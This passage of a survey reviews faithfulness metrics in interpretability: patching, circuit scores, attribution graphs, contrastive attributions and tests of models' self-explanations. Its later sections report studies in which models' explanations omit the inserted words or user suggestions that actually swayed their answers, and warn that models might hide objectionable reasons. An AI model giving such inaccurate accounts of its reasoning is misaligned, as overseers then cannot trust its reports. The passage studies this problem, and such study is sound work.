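| Model undecided between the two cities | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| All tokens equally likely | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | −0.01 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

The patch in the bottom row destroys the model's ability to answer, yet by logit difference it restores half of the clean behaviour. Its scores on probability and KL divergence are both negative. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, which would reveal the problem.

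Another difficulty arises when researchers test a whole circuit by keeping its components intact and overwriting everything else. If the circuit leaves out the suppressing heads, its logit difference can be larger than the full model's. The circuit may then seem to explain all of the behaviour, or more than all of it, even if it includes only half of the supporting heads.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran into this while automating the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. It overwrites each connection with its corrupted value and permanently removes the connection if this changes the chosen metric by less than a set threshold. In an early version that maximised logit difference on the name task, the logit difference ranged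 from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with a reference value of 3.55.

This also explains why researchers using logit difference find suppressing heads in one kind of experiment and miss them in another. When they patch one head at a time, a suppressing head shows a negative effect. A search that maximises logit difference removes the same head, because removing it raises the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the suppressing heads when they searched this way on the name task.

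They prefer KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the full model's output, in either direction. They compared the resulting circuits with ones found by hand, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the name task, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. On a date-completion task, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with probability difference. But another algorithm, which ranks components by gradients, did slightly better on both tasks without KL divergence. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the suppressing heads only at very small thresholds, which keep many more connections. KL divergence is also affected by changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

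### Faithfulness scores for whole circuits

A circuit's score depends on both the metric and how researchers disable the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

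Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over a set of similar prompts. Miller and colleagues found that overwriting individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did overwriting the circuit's heads at token positions where they were not supposed to matter. The version with individual connections and specific positions best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, and its median score was well above 100%.

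Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher results. A made-up example with two prompts shows why:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
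| Model confident | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Model nearly undecided | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Both, averaging first | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Both, averaging the percentages | – | – | 288% |

When the model is nearly undecided, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change produces a very large score. Normalised comprehensiveness has the same weakness. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first avoids these extremes but gives more weight to prompts on which the model strongly prefers the right name. It can also hide large errors that cancel out, since the 87% is an average and many individual prompts are far from it.

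Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct procedure, because the procedure partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if it is overwritten with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if it is overwritten with its value from another input, which changes nothing. Similarly, replacing activations with zeros can reveal the components that make GPT-2 produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over prompts that all call for a name leaves those components working.

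The direction of patching matters for a related reason. If two components can each produce the output alone, corrupting one of them in a clean run has no effect, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring either one in a corrupted run does. If the output needs both components, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

A high score also means less for a large circuit, since the complete model would score 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates a subgraph of a chosen size that approximates the full model's output. According to Hanna, in *Google PhD Fellowship*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) includes a track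 for comparing circuit-finding methods. If Miller and colleagues are right, however, the benchmark's ranking applies only to the method it uses to disable components.

### Which outputs an attribution graph explains

Activation patching requires the researcher to choose an output in advance. Attribution graphs, a newer method from the AI company Anthropic, cover the most probable outputs by default. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train millions of features to stand in for a model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a particular sport. The graph for a prompt shows how the input tokens and active features affect one another and the logits of possible next tokens.

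*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for making these graphs. According to its PyPI page, the library by default selects the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95, with a maximum of ten tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.96, it is the only output in the graph. Any token with a probability above 1/11 is included, because at most nine others can be more probable. A harmful continuation with a probability of 0.001 will usually be left out.

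Pruning favours probable outputs further. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. They add up a feature's influence on each selected token along all paths through the graph, and weight each token by its probability:

influence of a feature = Σ p(t) × (influence of the feature on token t), summed over the selected tokens

Suppose the graph includes one token with a probability of 0.90 and another with 0.05. A feature with an influence of 0.1 on only the likely token scores 0.09. A feature with an influence of 0.8 on only the unlikely token scores 0.04, so pruning will remove it first. To match the first feature's score, the second would need an influence 18 times as large as the first's.

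This is the clearest preference for high-probability behaviour in this section. It comes from how the method selects and weights outputs, since the connections measure effects on logits. The preference makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model will probably do next, but it is unhelpful for investigating a rare failure. The library also lets users specify their own targets, including unlikely tokens.

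Explaining each token's logit separately includes the components that a logit difference would cancel. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", in preparation for "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, but only a small share of the total influence passed through such features, even when the model was right. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest came from features that signal the need for an article and raise the logits of both "a" and "an".

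They then set the planning features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the right article. The probability fell when the right answer was "an" but hardly changed when it was "a". The smallest models predicted "a" every time, so "a" behaves like a default output that needs no plan. However, if the larger models were already almost certain of "a", the intervention could also have changed the logits without much effect on the probability. Measuring the logit difference between the two articles would help separate these explanations.

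Attribution graphs handle suppression better than a probability score in one respect. Pruning uses the absolute size of each effect, so an active feature that lowers a logit counts as much as one that raises it. But the graphs omit inactive features, and sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature has been switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer. The names of well-known people suppress these features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan does not show them by default. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

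The method's evaluation is also selective. Ameisen and colleagues tested their substitute on text where the original model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 0.8, to exclude tokens that were too easy. For their small research model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original in 50% of these cases. This figure excludes the model's mistakes and its most confident predictions, and it does not measure how well the graphs explain tokens the model ranked lower.

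## Explaining why a language model chose one word over another

In the Qwen-3 experiments, many features inside the model supported both "a" and "an". Words in a prompt can also support several predictions at once. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", partly because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "from" supports "running" and "crying" equally well. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary attribution methods often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". When the model chooses one token from tens of thousands, it settles the next word's part of speech, tense, number and meaning together, and a single heat map mixes the evidence for all of them.

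### Subtracting the alternative

Yin and Neubig borrow Lipton's distinction between fact and foil. The user names a foil token, and the method attributes the difference between the two outputs. If q(t) is the model's output for the chosen token and q(f) its output for the foil, the scores for word i are

contrastive gradient = ∇ᵢ [q(t) − q(f)]

contrastive erasure = [q(t) − q(t | i erased)] − [q(f) − q(f | i erased)]

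The gradient has one number for each number in the word's embedding. Adding up their absolute values shows how strongly the word affects the choice, but not which token it favours. Multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results gives a score whose sign shows which token the word favours. Erasure sets the word's embedding to zero and reruns the model.

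The table shows how the subtraction works, using invented logits.

| Word erased | Fall in logit of "barking" | Fall in logit of "crying" | Fall in logit of "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In Yin and Neubig's heat maps for GPT-2, "from" ranked first when there was no foil. With a foil, "from" almost disappeared and the top word depended on the foil. "Dog" ranked first in explaining why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" ranked first when the foil was "walking".

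The formulas don't specify whether q is a logit or a probability, which matters when the foil is improbable. Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.6 and "crying" 0.0012, and erasing some word divides both by three. The word raises both probabilities by the same factor, so its contrastive score should be zero. It is zero if q is a logit, but if q is a probability, the score is 0.4 − 0.0008, or about 0.399, almost the same as without a foil. Contrasting probabilities therefore works only when the foil is also fairly probable.

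An attribution can contain a contrast even without a named foil. The gradient of a token's probability compares that token with every other one, weighted by their probabilities, as in the formula for Grad-CAM's probability heat maps. If "running" has a probability of 0.3 and "crying" 0.001, the comparison with "running" gets 300 times the weight. An attribution with a named foil makes only the comparison with that foil.

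### Grammar tests and human predictions

To test the method, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The grammatical word is the fact and the ungrammatical word is the foil. Simple rules identify the word that determines which one is correct, here "teenagers", and a good explanation should rank it highly.

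Across 12 types of pair, contrastive explanations of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (a similar model) usually matched the rules better than ordinary explanations, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, which makes sense if ordinary attributions concentrate on the nearest word.

This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the rules pick out the word that *should* decide the choice. If GPT-2 had picked "themselves" because of "Many", a faithful explanation would highlight "Many" and score lower for it.

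Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Gradient-times-input maps raised this to 64.0%, or 65.6% in the contrastive version. Erasure maps raised it to 63.1%, or 64.6% in the contrastive version. Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive gains were statistically significant, but they are small. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the examples, and on those the students were right 52.3% of the time even with a contrastive explanation, little better than chance. The explanations therefore did not make the model's mistakes predictable, although mistakes are where an explanation would be most useful.

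### Classifiers and the two-class share

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the idea to text classifiers. The last layer of such a classifier multiplies h, a list of numbers that summarises the text internally, by a list of weights for each class. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives u, the only direction in h that affects the choice between them. Projecting h onto u discards everything else in h and leaves the logit difference unchanged.

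To measure the effect of a word or concept, they remove it and record the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities:

contrastive effect = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − the same share after removal

One classifier that Jacovi and colleagues studied decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Such classifiers are known to favour "follows" when the second sentence reuses words from the first. Jacovi and colleagues found that this word overlap counted heavily against "neutral" (an effect of 0.433) and hardly at all against "contradicts" (0.006). The development data has the same pattern. Only 6.7% of the examples with full overlap are neutral, while 29.6% are contradictions. An attribution for "follows" alone would not have shown which alternative the overlap counted against.

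Another classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men.

The two-class share ignores all other classes, but it is still a probability and flattens near 1. This may explain part of a result from Jacovi and colleagues, who masked names and pronouns in biographies that the model had labelled "paralegal". The share changed by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" and by 0.02 points against "composer". They conclude that the model uses demographic clues to separate similar professions. That is plausible, but "composer" was presumably a very improbable label for these texts, so the share would have barely changed even if masking had changed the logits a lot. Reporting the logit differences would settle the question.

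### From one word to a whole passage

People who use chatbots usually want an explanation of a sentence or a whole answer, which rarely has an obvious alternative to compare it with. Most methods instead remove parts of the prompt and measure how far the probability of the original output falls. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) show in *XPrompt* that removing one word at a time can miss important words. In the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing "doctor" changes little because the model can infer it from "patient", and vice versa, so "his" gets the highest score. XPrompt therefore searches for a set of words that lowers the probability most when removed together.

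The ceiling effect becomes extreme on this scale because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 100-token passage has a probability of 0.37 if each token has a probability of 0.99, but 0.00003 if each has 0.9. The first passage's probability can fall about 14,000 times as far as the second's, so raw scores for different passages are not comparable.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address a different omission. When a model reasons in steps, the prompt often affects the answer through an intermediate sentence, but the usual practice adds up only the prompt's direct influence. Their method, CAGE, scores how much every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the model, influences each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then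 passes the influence back from the answer through the intermediate sentences to the prompt.

Suppose an answer gets 0.8 of its influence from an intermediate step and 0.2 from prompt sentence B, and the step gets half of its influence from prompt sentence A and half from B. The direct method gives A no credit, while CAGE gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The total is always 1, whether the sentence being explained is probable or improbable. The drawback is that the total is also 1 for a sentence the model would have written with any prompt.

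Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracking the probability of the original output, where a smaller area under the curve is better. CAGE beat the direct version of the same attribution method in all 120 comparisons, by 11% to 16% on average. Both versions explain the same outputs, so the ceiling cannot account for CAGE's advantage. CAGE also did better in 17 of 20 comparisons on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, where the right attribution is known.

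Comparisons between the underlying methods are less reliable, because one of them closely resembles the test. It replaces single sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and records the fall in log-probability. On one dataset with Llama 3 8B, before CAGE was applied to either method, it scored 0.341 against 0.474 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. Some of that lead may come from the resemblance.

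### Text the model can write from memory

Deleting a source from the prompt shows its influence only if the model needed that source to produce its output. Suppose a prompt states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the model repeats both facts. With its source in the prompt, each sentence has a probability of 0.95. Without it, the sentence about Curie still has a probability of 0.90, because the model learned the fact in training, while the sentence about the meeting drops to 0.02. Measured by the drop in probability, a perfect attribution can score 0.05 for the sentence about Curie and 0.93 for the sentence about the meeting.

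Both sentences are equally probable to begin with, but the one about Curie is a default output, so even a perfect explanation of it scores low. Taking logarithms does not fix this, because the highest possible score is then 0.05 for the Curie sentence and 3.9 for the other.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, ran into this problem with a method that needs only a model's text. They train a small network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, then use it to train a second network, ESCI, which selects the prompt sentences responsible for a given output sentence. To test the selection, they rerun the language model with only those prompt sentences, then without them, and measure how much of the original output sentence remains each time. Their "comprehensiveness" is the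 amount that remains when the selected sentences are removed, so lower is better, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention.

Their main measure uses a separate classifier to test whether the new text entails the original sentence. Another measure is the log-likelihood of the original sentence, with the same kind of normalisation that Carton and colleagues used, so that the empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1.

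The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B writing biographies from lists of facts.

| How the prompt sentences were selected | Entailment, selection alone (high is good) | Entailment, selection removed (low is good) | Likelihood, selection alone (high is good) | Likelihood, selection removed (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.830 | 0.409 |
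| Matching words with the output | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.922 | 0.197 |
| At random | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.420 | 0.600 |

Removing the sentences that share words with the output makes the original wording much less likely, yet entailment stays above 0.5. Rezaee and colleagues say the scores are bounded because models can write plausible text from memory. The biographies describe people with Wikipedia pages, so memory is probably part of the reason.

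The entailment measure may be another part of the explanation. The classifier can also answer "neutral", but Rezaee and colleagues drop that option and compare only entailment with contradiction. New text that does not mention the original fact could then score anywhere, including above 0.5. Their results for Gemma-2-9B hint at this. They select every sentence with a positive score, and attention weights are always positive, so attention-based methods should select almost the whole prompt and leave almost nothing after removal. Yet entailment after removal was 0.859, far higher than ESCI's 0.572. Memory can hardly explain that if the remaining prompt no longer identified the subject of the biography.

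As with soft deletion, a method does better in both tests when it selects more text, and the random baseline selects few sentences.

The rescaled likelihood corrects for text that the model knows already, but it magnifies small changes in such text, as normalised comprehensiveness does.

A low score for the Curie sentence is reasonable if the score is meant to show whether the model needed the source, since it mostly didn't. But someone checking a citation may want to know whether the model used the source, and the model's memory can hide this just as Billy's throw hides the effect of Suzy's. To test for use, one could change the source to say "Gdańsk" and see whether the output does too.

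### Rewriting the input instead of deleting from it

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested attribution methods by changing the input, though for classification rather than remembered facts. A language model labels a text, such as a film review, and a contrastive attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens and use a second model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label. If the first model's label does not change, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. They consider a method more faithful if fewer tokens have to be masked before the label changes.

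The editor models were trained on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, each followed by its label and the complete original, and their rewrites read like ordinary text, as intended. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original texts. For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b, more than 93% of film-review sentences were out-of-distribution when mask symbols replaced the important tokens, compared with between 1% and 11% of the editors' rewrites. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the film-review task, the two methods gave almost the same result. The objection to deletion is therefore much more serious for general-purpose models, the kind people mostly use.

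The rankings of the attribution methods were also similar across editors, whereas deleting tokens, masking them and hiding them from attention gave conflicting rankings for the off-the-shelf model. The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked in film-review sentences with one of the editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never flipped count as 50%.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Off-the-shelf Gemma |
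|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Simple methods did best, and integrated gradients did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. The random baseline is almost the same in both columns, so the two models' labels were about equally easy to flip. The weaker results on the right therefore seem to come from the attributions. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the off-the-shelf model.

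Like other tests that record only whether the class changes, this one disadvantages confident predictions, although every method here explains the same predictions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may flip a label by exploiting a shortcut in the model. A flip shows that changing those words can change the answer, but it doesn't show that they produced the original answer.

### Who chooses the alternative?

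The contrastive logit formula does not include probability, but researchers often use probability to choose which outputs it compares. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh always use the label with the second-highest logit as the foil. Yin and Neubig chose half of the word pairs in their study with students by ranking pairs on how much probability GPT-2 gives to each word when the other is correct.

It is a reasonable default, though people do not seem to choose foils that way. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment with 200 people and 15 short scenarios. Some participants picked the foil, the alternative that a questioner had in mind. Others judged what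 would happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

A model's runner-up token is the closest thing to a prior expectation, but it reflects what the model expected, not what the questioner did. Language models may not be a reliable substitute for asking the user. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, but two smaller models agreed in only 6 and 5.

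The exact choice of foil, the word the target is compared with, sometimes hardly matters. Yin and Neubig grouped thousands of foils by the explanations they produced and found that related words tend to end up in the same group. For the target "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "English" another. Comparing "black" with any other colour would therefore give much the same explanation, while comparing it with a nationality would give a different one.

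The choice of foil matters more when researchers study errors. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in failed answers by small Qwen3 models. Their foil was the highest-ranked alternative that put the model back on a correct path, which they found using the model's own ranking and those of stronger models. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

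Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. Outside mathematics, the attributions gave a visible clue in most of these pairs. For example, a model told not to use commas wrote one anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score. Many of the mathematical errors, such as a wrong digit in the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20, remained unexplained. The success rate doesn't cover failures that changing a single token can't repair, or near ties, which the logit threshold excludes.

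The contrastive method does not require any of these selection rules. A researcher worried about a harmful reply can choose its opening token as the fact, even at a probability of 0.001, and the opening token of a refusal, at 0.9, as the foil. The logit difference is then −6.8, and the attributions show which words in the prompt narrowed or widened that gap. BLiMP's pairs also fix both words in advance, without using the model's probabilities, but their answer key comes from English grammar, and no such key exists for harmful replies.

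## Models that explain themselves: inserting a word and checking whether it is mentioned

Most people who use a language model never see an attribution score. They ask the model why it gave an answer, and it replies with a sentence or a paragraph. These explanations have no scores, and many of their words don't appear in the input, so researchers can't delete the top-ranked words and measure the fall in probability. Instead, they add a word to the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the word.

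### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure as the counterfactual test. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It chose "neither". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradicts", but explained that "A man is not a tall person". The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

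Atanasova and colleagues tested small language models trained to answer and explain. They searched in two ways for inserted words that changed a model's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation. A second network proposed words likely to change the answer, and, separately, a program inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. For the worst model on each dataset, they found such an insertion for 37% of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, 52% of the items in ComVE (identifying which of two sentences defies common sense) and 59% of the multiple-choice questions in CoS-E.

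These figures do not measure how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Each method tried up to 16 insertions per input, and a longer search could have found more failures. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on other words in the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues expected this to be rare and thought the explanation should mention the word anyway. This fits Woodward's account, in which the word matters because inserting it changes the outcome.

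Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that many tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. The objection is fair with regard to mechanism, since the counterfactual test never examines the model's internals. But the test does show, by changing the input, that the answer depended on the inserted word.

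The test also leaves out most of a model's confident answers. It counts an explanation only if the inserted adjective changes the answer, and a single adjective will rarely change an answer with a probability of 0.99. The test therefore provides little evidence about how faithfully a model explains these answers.

### From pass or fail to a correlation

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) found two flaws in the test. A model that repeats the whole input as its explanation passes perfectly, because the explanation always includes the inserted word. The test also ignores any change in probability that leaves the top answer the same. An insertion that moves an answer from 49% to 51% can count as relevant, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not, even though the change is 24 times as large.

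Their replacement measures the size of the change with the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, summed over all classes c

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. With two classes, the changes just described have distances of 0.02 and 0.48. The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 for yes, 0 for no). Repeating the input in the explanation no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions the word whether or not the word had any effect.

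In one example, Llama 2 had to compare a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage with "The horses are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted its probabilities by a distance of 0.7, and its new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is odd, but this counts in the model's favour because the word had a large effect and the explanation mentions it.

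The table gives results for two sizes of Llama 2 that answered first and explained afterwards. ECQA uses the same kind of questions as CoS-E but has longer human explanations.

| Dataset | Failures on the original test, 7B (low is good) | CCT, 7B (high is good) | Failures on the original test, 70B (low is good) | CCT, 70B (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 32.5% | 0.245 | 29.3% | 0.411 |
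| ECQA | 30.4% | 0.047 | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 81.3% | 0.040 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The 70B model has its best result on the original test, and its worst correlation, on ECQA. Its explanations there tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most insertions, whether or not these affect the answer. The repetition may come partly from the prompts. Each contained 20 worked examples with human explanations, and the model was imitating annotators who wrote at length.

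*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the uncorrected test to judge whether a model improves its explanations by revising them. A revision that only made the explanations longer could lower the failure rate.

The CCT has a bias of its own because it measures changes on the probability scale. The same shift in logits produces a larger distance when the model's prediction is uncertain than when it is confident, so mentioning the inserted word raises the correlation more in the uncertain case. If the distance in the confident case is below average, mentioning the word there lowers the correlation.

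Changes between very small probabilities add little to the distance. If an inserted word raises the probability of a harmful answer a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, the distance may be only about 0.01. Siegel and colleagues chose the measure partly because it gives little weight to such changes, which are unlikely to affect classification.

### Confident models and long explanations

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with 75 models from 13 families. It also tried a simpler correlation, the phi-CCT, which replaces the TVD with a yes or no for whether the top answer changed. This version doesn't need the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Across all models and prompts, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test explained 9%. Penalising needless mentions therefore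 seems to matter far more than measuring the exact size of each change.

The 2025 study also found a problem with correlation itself. Most random insertions have almost no effect. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. When insertions that change the answer are this rare, a model that mentions a moderate share of the others will have mostly needless mentions. If π is the share of insertions that change the answer, h the share of these that the explanations mention, and f the share of the others that they mention, then

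phi-CCT = (h − f) × √[π(1 − π) / (m(1 − m))], where m = πh + (1 − π)f

Here m is the share of all insertions that the explanations mention. The next table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

| Style | Mentions of words that changed the answer (h) | Mentions of other words (f) | phi-CCT if 1.4% change the answer | phi-CCT if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
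| Long | 90% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The short style scores higher than the long style when few insertions change the answer, but lower when half of them do. In practice, Siegel and colleagues also found that Qwen had higher correlations when prompted for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones.

The formula also puts confident models at a disadvantage, which biases it against high-probability behaviour. Two models can mention words at the same rates, as in the "short" row, yet score 0.42 and 0.18 only because the second model's answers are harder to change.

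Their solution, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier that flags words as important. They prompt a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot h against f for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, including the points for never and always mentioning the word. A model whose mentions carry no information gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. A model that could produce both styles in the table would get 0.81, even if its answers rarely changed.

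Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones, and all the faithfulness metrics rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on harmless tasks could make models look more faithful than they are. On common-sense questions, people would probably approve of an accurate model's real reasons, so there is no incentive to hide them. Oversight is meant for cases where people would object to the real reasons, such as deception or demographic bias.

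Some evidence supports the warning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and had a second model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both got 35% on a score that combines detections with false alarms, so the larger model's reasoning was no better at revealing the hints' influence.

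Researchers have begun to train models on these measures. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward an explanation if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. They balance the data so that half of the insertions change the answer. Otherwise a model could earn most of the reward by never mentioning insertions. For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the phi-CCT from near zero to 0.536 on random words and 0.664 on hints about the user's opinion. The explanations became shorter, which may leave out context that a human reader needs. The researchers used the model's answers before training to label which insertions mattered, and concede that part of the gain may come from its answers drifting towards those labels.

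The choice of faithfulness metric can change which explanations look best. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' self-explanations by two other metrics and found that the two rankings can differ substantially.

### Which source did the answer depend on?

Chatbots often receive material along with a question, such as a web page or the user's guess. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". To check the line, they removed the information and reran the model four times. They count the information as influential if the model originally gave the answer that the information supports, but gave it in at most one of the reruns. They count it as non-influential if the model originally gave a different answer, or gave the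 supported answer in at least three reruns. They leave out the remaining cases.

Eleven leading models did badly at mentioning users' suggestions only when the suggestions were influential. Nine of them mentioned only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, and GPT-5.5 mentioned 55% and 23%, respectively. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of case was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

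Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own responses, changing only the last line to match the results of the reruns. The table gives error rates (lower is better) for user suggestions before and after training.

| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
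| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

The untrained Qwen3-8B almost never credited a suggestion it hadn't needed, but only because it wrote "none" nearly every time. Training had to target the final line directly. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained the model to report influence in its hidden reasoning, its average accuracy reached 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the part users see.

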